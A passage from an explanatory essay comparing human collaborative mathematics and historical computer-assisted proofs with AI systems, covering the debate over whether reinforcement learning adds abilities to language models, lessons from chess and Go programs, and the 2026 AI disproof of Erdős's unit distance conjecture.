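In a later project, Polymath8, dozens of people shared the work of improving a result about prime numbers, but the main new methods came from individuals. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Within months the Polymath group had reduced this number to 4,680. James Maynard then reduced it to 600 with a different method, and Tao independently found a similar method at about the same time. The group used the new method to reach 246 in 2014.

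Polymath5 began work on the Erdős discrepancy problem in 2010 but did not solve it. The problem asks whether, in every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, sums of evenly spaced terms can get arbitrarily far from zero. The group reduced this to a more manageable question but could not answer it. Tao solved the problem in 2015 by combining the group's reduction with a new result in number theory by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. More participants in 2010 could have helped only if some of them had found that result, or a way to do without it, five years early.

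The classification of finite simple groups is a much larger example of shared work. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of journal articles, mostly published from 1955 to 2004. If each mathematician spent ten years on it, the proof took about 1,000 person-years.

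Mathematicians could share the work of classifying the finite simple groups because the problem splits into many cases, and in 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a plan for dividing it up. But some steps had to come first, including a 255-page proof that Walter Feit and John Thompson published in 1963. They proved that any simple group with an odd number of elements has a prime number of elements. Every other finite simple group therefore contains a symmetry that undoes itself when repeated, and later mathematicians used these symmetries to tell the groups apart.

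Individual ability also made a large difference in the classification of finite simple groups. Michael Aschbacher, who entered the field in the early 1970s, settled so many cases that the work went much faster than most experts had expected. Nearly all of it was done by 1983, when Daniel Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete, but one case depended on an unfinished manuscript. The proof had this gap until 2004, when Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in a work of 1,221 pages.

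These projects show that groups of about 30 to 100 people can do mathematics that one person could hardly finish alone. Mathematicians have very little experience with teams of thousands, so any estimate of what such a team could prove is mostly a guess.

### What training adds to a language model

Researchers can study the trade-off between ability and attempts more directly in language models, because they can run one model on the same problem thousands of times. A developer first trains a *base model* to predict text. Many developers then use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. After this training, models usually do much better on their first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or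 only helps them find, in fewer attempts, solutions that the base model would have found with more.

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For a single problem, the repeated-attempts formula gives this chance, with k in place of N. A test's score is the average over its problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In the mathematics tests, both versions received the same prompts, without worked examples, and the same settings for randomness and length. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models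 caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

They also followed a smaller model through its training. The table gives its scores on competition problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
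| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two columns can move in opposite directions because training affects easy and hard problems differently. If training raises p from 10% to 50% on an easy problem, pass@256 hardly changes, because the base model was already almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts. If training lowers p from 1% to 0.01% on a hard problem, pass@256 falls from 92% to about 3%.

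Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem contest for strong school students. The base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The researchers concluded that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained model can do.

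Some of the paper's own results support a weaker conclusion, that training clearly made success more frequent but did not always reduce the range of problems the model could solve. Six training algorithms, each tried on the smaller model, gave pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7% on the unseen competition problems, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Three of the six scored very slightly above the base model, and pass@1 more than doubled in every case.

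### Lucky answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k gives credit even when a model reasons badly and reaches the right answer by luck. This becomes likely with enough attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so by the repeated-attempts formula, someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries.

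Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even at 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it showed no improvement on a test with many physics problems. Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning because there were too many solutions for people to read. They checked some of its judgements by hand and accept that it makes mistakes.

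Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were only guessing by reading their reasoning on the hardest problems. On a test of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that it answered correctly. On the AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding a case they could not decide. These samples are small, but the programming tests showed the same pattern as the mathematics tests, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of checks by luck. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' success on the AIME, but not the whole pattern.

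### Longer training and partial credit

Another reply was that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. In 2025 a group at the chip company NVIDIA introduced ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The group reported that the trained model could solve problems its base model could not, especially puzzles on which the base model had been weak.

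In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. On a few kinds of puzzle, the first version kept its lead over the base model at the largest number of attempts shown. Four of the researchers had worked on ProRL, so the test was not independent, but they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

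Training can take the place of repeated attempts. On one hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL-trained model was right 96% of the time on its first attempt and the base model 12% of the time, but both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts at each. If the base model had a 12% chance on every problem, 25 attempts at each would have been enough to match the trained model's single attempt.

Wu and colleagues also explain why neither side can mean that a solution was strictly impossible for the base model. A language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, however small, so it has some chance of writing any text. Yue and colleagues similarly note that even random sampling of words would find a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. The question is therefore whether training raises a chance that was too small to matter, which is close to the test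 for a new capability when comparing AI with people.

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Beyond* with 181 school-level competition problems, each of which at least one small model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. They took the problems that a given base model had failed and counted how many its trained version could solve in the same number of attempts. The two ProRL models solved 7.8% and 9.6% of these problems, and another model trained by reinforcement learning solved 21%. Two models that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions (*distillation*) solved 59% and 66%. The models differed in other ways too, which may also have affected the results, but Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike RLVR, extended what a model could solve.

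The smaller percentages need some caution, because a base model may have failed on some problems through bad luck. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. So it might solve a few of these problems on a second run without further training.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a much larger effect. They adapted a puzzle game in which the player builds factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns they carry. In their version, the model describes each factory as a program in a language they invented so that no model could have seen solutions. On one family of these puzzles, a model with four billion parameters solved none in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary training also failed, because the model never produced a correct program for the training to reinforce.

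Sun and colleagues then gave the model partial credit for each check its program passed, before switching to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Failing 128 times on one puzzle only rules out a success rate above about 2% per attempt, but failing on a whole family of puzzles is stronger evidence that the base model could not solve them. In other tests, training helped models with harder versions of familiar tasks, but they still struggled with tasks that needed a qualitatively different approach.

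With partial credit, the model could make measurable progress and no longer had to find a complete solution by chance. Checking each step reduced three million attempts to 40 in the earlier example for the same reason.

### The dispute in 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits evidence from both sides. In standard training, a model often makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably around 1 in 8, which makes its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems.

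In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A falling average like this can hide real gains, since some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, although more stopped being solvable. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

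Other papers support each side. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much longer training raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper considers a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model produces solutions it could already produce, unless something from outside helps it explore. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training on a planned sequence of problems.

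This was still disputed in October, when *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argued that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. The results so far suggest that ordinary pass-or-fail training mostly reduces the number of attempts a model needs, while partial credit, a stronger teacher or a focus on unsolved problems can sometimes add abilities that a few hundred attempts would not replace.

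### Can a team of people be compared with repeated runs of a model?

The experiments show that more attempts cannot always replace ability, even on problems that are not very hard for people. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found 41 problems that none of their 11 base models solved in 1,024 attempts each, but that larger models could solve. A language model rated how hard the problems would be for people, and the hardest of the 41 scored only 6.5 out of 10.

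But 1,024 runs of a fixed model are a poor substitute for 1,024 people. Every run starts with the same knowledge and learns nothing from the others, while people have different backgrounds, discuss their failures and can spend a year learning a new subject. A human team may therefore solve a problem that none of its members could have solved at the start. The model that Sun and colleagues trained is a closer comparison because it also learned from partial success.

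The dispute is also about how models compare with their own earlier versions, so resolving it either way would not tell us how AI compares with people. Even if reinforcement learning adds only speed, the base model might have learned from a vast amount of text to combine ideas in ways that a human team could not match within any realistic budget. If training does add new abilities, people may already have them, as they do for the school problems in most of these tests. The models in these experiments were small, and none was among the systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

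To make the same measurement for people, researchers would need to know how many serious attempts mathematicians had made on a problem and how different those attempts were. Mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts, so for most open problems nobody knows either.

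## What did earlier computer results beyond human labour show?

Long before the AI results of 2026, mathematicians relied on computers for work that no person could finish. In the best-known cases, people supplied the method and the computer did the checking, so few mathematicians thought the computer had more insight than they did. Games allow a more direct comparison between people and machines, because people can play against a machine and try to learn from its moves.

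### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976.

Appel and Haken's proof starts by supposing that some maps need a fifth colour, and considers the smallest of them. In an account for general readers, they explain its two basic ideas. A set of arrangements of countries, called configurations, is *unavoidable* if every map of a standard type contains at least one of them. A configuration is *reducible* if the smallest map needing five colours could not contain it. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain a configuration that it cannot contain, so no map needs five colours.

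Appel and Haken found their unavoidable set by discharging, a method invented by the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch. Mathematicians assign each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, and the charges over the whole map always add up to 12. They then move charge between countries by fixed rules that keep the total the same, so at least one country must end with a positive charge. By working out what can surround such a country, they get a list of configurations, at least one of which must appear in every map.

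The two men kept revising the rules to get a list that the computer could handle. Bellenot explains in *Color My World* that they gave up on a configuration if the computer could not show it was reducible within 90 minutes on one IBM model or 30 minutes on a faster one. In *the four color theorem* (2009), a computer scientist who talked to Haken recalls that Haken treated the problem more like an engineering project than a delicate proof. The final list had 1,834 configurations, later cut to 1,482, according to the encyclopedia article *Four color theorem*. The computer took about 1,200 hours to check them, while people verified by hand that the list was unavoidable, which took over 400 pages.

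Yang-Hui He, in *AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics*, lists this proof among those that are impossible without a computer. Maths Careers, a website for students, says the checking was too long for "even an army of mathematicians", but that depends on how many people share the work. The largest configurations had a ring of 14 countries around them, which has 199,291 essentially different colourings. If all 1,482 configurations had rings that large, people would have had about 295 million colourings to check. At a minute each, this would take about 2,500 person-years, or two and a half times the rough estimate for the classification of finite simple groups. At an hour each, it would take about 150,000 person-years. Even at one mistake per 10,000 colourings, people would make about 30,000 mistakes.

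The checking needed patience and accuracy, but the idea behind it was Heesch's. *An unavoidable set of D-reducible configurations* (2009) notes that every proof up to then had followed his outline. One of these, by Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, needed only 633 configurations, according to *An Introduction to the Discharging Method* (2017). Human reasoning is still necessary here. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) proves a stronger result by combining computation with human argument, because one part involves far too many configurations for a computer to go through.

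### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers for which a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two sets so that neither contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible.

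There are 2^7825 ways to divide the numbers up to 7,825 into two sets, far too many to try one by one. Heule and his colleagues used SAT solvers, programs that look for a set of yes-or-no choices satisfying a list of conditions. Each choice can force others. For example, if 3 and 4 are in the same set, 5 has to go in the other. One solver looked for choices with as many consequences as possible and used them to split the problem into a million cases, and then into billions of smaller ones. Another solver showed that every case led to a contradiction.

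The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, or 35,000 hours of processor time. The researchers had estimated 300,000 hours before they adjusted the rules for choosing where to split the problem by hand, so their changes cut the processor time by almost nine-tenths.

The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Reading it once at ten characters a second would take about 2.8 million person-years. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), another group reconstructed the proof and confirmed all one million cases with a checking program they had formally proved correct.

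People can follow the last step of the argument. Every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one set and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so adding 7,825 to either set would complete a triple. But only the computation shows that those four numbers always fall this way, and Heule and colleagues leave open whether there is a proof that people could read.

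No realistic workforce could have done this by hand. If people were allowed only pencil and paper, the solver's success would count as a new capability, even though the solver worked by doing simple eliminations very fast. A fairer comparison with AI would also allow people to use ordinary software, which three researchers used to solve this problem.

### Does a proof have to be readable?

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted Appel and Haken's proof had changed what "proof" means. Until then, he thought, a mathematician could survey a proof and be convinced by following it. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. People believed it because they trusted that the machine had run its program correctly, which is a belief about a physical object, based on experience. He concluded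 that if this counts as a proof, mathematics depends partly on experiment.

Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs that other Martians can follow, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them. They trust him enough to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer has the same logical form, although we have better reasons to trust the computer.

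The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that a proof does not have to be surveyable to be a proof. People need to survey it only to check that it is one, and computers gave them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that ordinary proofs also depend on experience, since anyone who does a long calculation has to trust their memory and notes. The two-decade gap in the classification of finite simple groups supports their point. Ulrich Schmidt also found an error in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that people had checked by hand.

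A journal's referees faced the same problem with the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls can fill more than about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, following a strategy that László Fejes Tóth had begun to develop in the 1950s. Their proof combined a long written argument with large computer calculations, including nearly a thousand inequalities. The referees found every assertion they examined in detail essentially correct, but they could not check everything. The full proof came out only in 2006, "without complete certification from the referees" (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*).

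Hales announced in 2003 that he would produce a formal proof. The project became a collaboration of 22 people, who corrected hundreds of small errors. They also rewrote the argument to make it easier to formalise, so they do not claim the original was free of errors. Checking the inequalities alone takes about 5,000 hours of processor time, but the core of HOL Light, the main proof checker they used, is only a few hundred lines long, so people can read all of it. This partly answers Tymoczko, because readers no longer have to trust a mass of specialised code, though they still have to trust the machine that runs the checker.

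Whether people can survey a proof does not show how much ability was needed to find it. The unreadable proofs produced by Simon, who is a genius, raise the same worry about trust as the one produced by Appel and Haken's computer, which was not. The fact that nobody can survey the Riemann proof is therefore poor evidence that finding it took insight.

### Many chess players against one

In 1999, Microsoft organised an online chess game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and anyone who wanted to play. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part and chose each move by vote. Four young players recommended moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, organised much of the analysis on a public forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves over four months, but the game was close for a long time. He later said he had never put so much effort into a game.

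Almost none of the voters could have given Kasparov a difficult game alone, so pooling their efforts clearly helped. The way they pooled them probably mattered too, since Anatoly Karpov had beaten the World in 32 moves in a similar vote in 1996, with much less organised discussion. But strong players led the analysis in the 1999 game and many participants used chess programs, so it does not show what weak players can do in large numbers. Kasparov also admitted to reading the forum, where he could see what his opponents were planning.

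Kasparov had already lost a match in 1997 to IBM's computer Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second. In three minutes, a typical time for one move, it could examine about 36 billion. At one position a second, examining that many would take about 5,000 person-years of work. People had written the rules Deep Blue used to judge positions, so most of its advantage came from how many positions it could examine.

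### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. The program had learned to predict human moves from records of human games, and had then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move.

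If the estimate was right and players chose independently, a group of about 30,000 given the same position would have had a 95% chance of including at least one who chose the move. The group would also have had to recognise that the move was good, and if it had decided by majority vote, it would have rejected it. Humans can find rare moves too, as Lee did in the fourth game, which he won with the help of his 78th move. AlphaGo had also rated that move at about 1 in 10,000.

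Whole games are better evidence of a gap in ability than a single move. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, three games to none. That week it also beat a team of five leading Chinese professionals who discussed their moves. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that months later the same version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from games against itself.

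*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares human and AI players on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into an expected result. No person has been rated above 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With that gap, the best human would win about one game in 1,600. This figure is approximate because AlphaGo Zero's rating came from games against other programs.

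AlphaGo Zero played about 29 million training games. People have played many more games of Go than that throughout history, but no single person could learn from all of them. AlphaGo Zero's advantage came partly from combining so much experience in one player.

Such programs still have weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program much stronger than any professional, by surrounding its stones in a way it did not detect. He had learned the tactic from a program trained to find such flaws.

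### What players learned from the machines

Human Go players improved once strong Go programs became available. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. For the first 60 moves of each game, they used the program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's choice. The quality of human moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

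Players also began to leave familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, a move that made the sequence new was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game had reached a sequence nobody had played before. This suggests that players had not simply memorised the program's moves. KataGo's ratings are not neutral, since players who trained with similar programs would tend to choose moves it rates highly, but it is far stronger than any human judge. *Computers and chess masters* describes further evidence from South Korea, where Go players who had no access to such programs during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

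Over 66 years, thousands of professionals studied Go full time without discovering much of what they later learned from the programs within a few years. These ideas were far harder for them to discover than to learn.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues found the same difference in a controlled experiment (*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 2026). Participants collected points by moving through a network of links, and the best strategy was to accept early losses in order to reach large rewards later. Each group had five generations of players, who could watch someone from the previous generation. In the 15 all-human groups, one of 600 participants discovered the strategy. Another 15 groups included three machine players in the first generation, and in nine of these groups people learned the strategy and kept it through the last generation.

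The machines practised on 1,000 networks in the five minutes people spent on six, so part of their advantage came from extra labour. But people also tried paths with several losses less often than they would have by choosing at random, so adding more people with the same habit would have been an inefficient way to find the strategy.

Chess provides a test with some of the best human players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that separated the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that helped a weaker version of the program improve and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They called these patterns concepts and turned each one into a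 set of chess puzzles.

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that four grandmasters tried some chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The four included the former world champions Vladimir Kramnik and Hou Yifan, and Dommaraju Gukesh, who later became world champion. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

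| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's concepts and 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen at once. The pawn's new position made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

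This is encouraging but weak evidence that people can learn such concepts. The study had only four players and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues accept that the players may partly have learned to look for stranger moves in general. They also distinguish superhuman knowledge and reasoning from computing power, which puzzles cannot teach. Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, they were still far from able to beat AlphaZero.

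### How far games resemble research

Every game of Go ends with a winner, even when both players are bad, so AlphaGo Zero could learn something from each of its games. A failed attempt to prove a conjecture often gives no comparable feedback. Formal mathematics is the part of research most like a game, because Lean applies fixed rules and can check whether a proof is correct. But no rule determines which theorems are worth proving or which new definitions will be useful. In biomedicine, each experiment takes time and materials, so no laboratory can run tens of millions of them for practice.

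People may also learn less from machines in science than they have in Go. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaGo with AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which they say has not yet given researchers new intuitions.

A large group of weaker thinkers can also do better at research than at a game. A Go player has to choose well repeatedly, and a single mistake can lose the game, but a research community can make thousands of mistakes and still succeed if one person has the right idea and others recognise it. People who would lose almost every game to a machine may therefore still match some of its discoveries.

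## Could mathematicians have solved the open problems that AI solved in 2026?

A research community needs only one person with the right idea to solve a problem, but for 80 years nobody who had the right idea about the unit distance conjecture carried it through. The construction that disproved the conjecture shows fairly precisely what idea a mathematician would have needed.

### From Erdős's grid to fields of high degree

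The problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among n points in the plane, that can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found more pairs in the grid by using a distance longer than the grid spacing. Two grid points lie √m apart whenever their horizontal and vertical gaps, a and b, satisfy a² + b² = m, and some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is 1 + 64 and also 16 + 49, so a point deep inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Erdős chose an m with many such sums and shrank the grid until √m became one unit. This gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant.

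As n grows, log log n grows too, though extremely slowly, so the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that this happens in every arrangement, but for infinitely many n, the OpenAI model's arrangements contain at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin then showed δ can be 0.014. The true exponent could still be anything from 1.014 to 4/3, an upper limit that dates from 1984.

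The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. These are the whole numbers of one *number field*, a system that mathematicians build by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. Other number fields have their own whole numbers, so the natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to pick another field and let the set of points grow. Sawin explains in Alon and colleagues that this looks unpromising, because the calculation gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks, and so the choice of field seems not to matter.

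The AI model instead kept the set of primes fixed and used fields of higher and higher *degree*. A field's degree is the number of independent components in each of its numbers (a + bi has two). In the fields the model used, a number with 2f components can also be written as f coordinates, each a point in the plane. The construction divides the field's whole numbers by a fixed denominator, keeps every result whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of a centre, and plots only the first coordinate of each. This gives at most C^f points, for a constant C.

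Suppose the field also contains many numbers whose coordinates all have length 1. Adding one of these to a plotted point moves it by one unit, often onto another plotted point. With enough such numbers, the number of unit pairs exceeds the number of points by a factor that grows exponentially with f. Since the number of points also grows exponentially with f, this factor is a fixed power of the number of points.

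In the simplified proof, a single prime gives enough of these numbers. In a suitable field, a prime such as 101 breaks into f mirror-image pairs of factors. If there are k + 1 ways to share out each pair, there are (k + 1)^f combinations. These fall into h classes, where h depends on the field, so at least (k + 1)^f/h of them share a class. Comparing the combinations in that class produces numbers of length 1. The argument fails if h grows too fast, but in the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of fields in which h grows slowly enough.

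Mathematicians already had all these tools. Hendrik Lenstra had used such towers to build error-correcting codes, and others had used them to pack spheres in high-dimensional spaces, where it is natural to try fields of high degree. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The model's new step was to apply the towers to points in a plane.

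### How close people had come

At least one person came close. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, writes in Alon and colleagues that he had worked briefly on a counterexample built from a varying family of number fields, but kept their degree bounded. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. He adds that even someone who knows the general plan has to choose how large the primes and the region should be and how the primes should split.

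His attempt shows that people could think of the idea. It also counts against Schneier's view that a suitable expert who set out to refute the conjecture would probably have succeeded, because a very suitable expert tried and gave up, although he didn't spend long on it. Most others never tried. Gowers admits that it had not occurred to him to look for a disproof, because a closely related conjecture of Erdős's had turned out to be true and he assumed this one would too.

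Gowers's list of hints gives a rough idea of how much was missing. Sawin contributed one hint, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded, but he doubted that even this would turn the rest into an exercise. Gowers thinks the whole list would be fairly short. If it came to 20 bits, trying all of the roughly one million possibilities would take about 520 person-years at an hour each, which mathematicians could have spent on the problem since 1946. At a week each, it would take about 21,000 person-years, which they almost certainly could not have spent. On the budget reading, the answer therefore depends on the length of the list in bits and the time per try, and nobody has measured either.

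### What people did once they knew the answer

Within about a week of the announcement, mathematicians had used the same approach on another famous problem. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) concerns the sums and products of every pair of numbers in a finite set. The set 1, 2, 3, …, N produces few different sums but many different products, while the powers of 2 produce few products but many sums. Erdős conjectured in the 1970s that for any set of N numbers, at least one of the two counts, different sums or different products, should be close to N².

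Bloom and colleagues found arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both stay below N^(2 − c), where c is a fixed positive number that they roughly estimate can be about 0.00000087. The numbers in these sets come from fields of high degree. The conjecture for whole numbers remains open. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma, but the main ideas were their own. They say their construction needed far less number theory than the unit distance construction.

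Mathematicians had about 50 years to find the easier of the two constructions, and they found it only after an AI system had found the harder one. On the budget reading, the sum-product result was well within human reach. But the mathematicians had the AI's proof to guide them, and professional Go players had also learned quickly from machines what they had failed to discover in decades.

### Hoel's demand for controls

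The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* that the unit distance result did not by itself show that OpenAI's model had a new ability. He writes that such a claim needs controls, meaning evidence that earlier models could not have found the proof. Without them, the success might have come from trying many problems, from something unusually easy about this one, or from better prompting.

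Hoel's main evidence is that the mathematician Xiao Ma got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to produce the same disproof. Hoel read the exchange and reports that Ma gave very few hints. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier.

Telling a model that a disproof exists gives it a large hint and also changes how persistently it works on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem when they said that nobody knew the answer, and did better when they misleadingly presented the problem as easy.

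*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports a test in which researchers ran many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model available before May, without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the system carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts. It ended with a 22-page draft containing the central design of OpenAI's construction, which it had found independently. The draft wasn't yet a proof, and the researchers chose the problem knowing that a model had already solved it.

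On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten new results from an early version of its model Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that Anthropic's public model Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Alpöge works for a competitor, and eWeek notes that nobody had made a proper public comparison. But thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* also quotes a report that two public models from different companies had each proved one of the ten in an ordinary chat window.

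These reproductions support Hoel's point that OpenAI's newest model may not have been the first able to find the disproof. They are much weaker evidence about whether people could have found it, because if ChatGPT 5.5 Pro already could, AI may simply have gained the ability earlier than OpenAI's announcement suggested. A comparable test of people would use a group of number theorists who had not heard the news and knew only what Ma told the model. Nobody ran that test in May, and it is now too late to run it on this problem.

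### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

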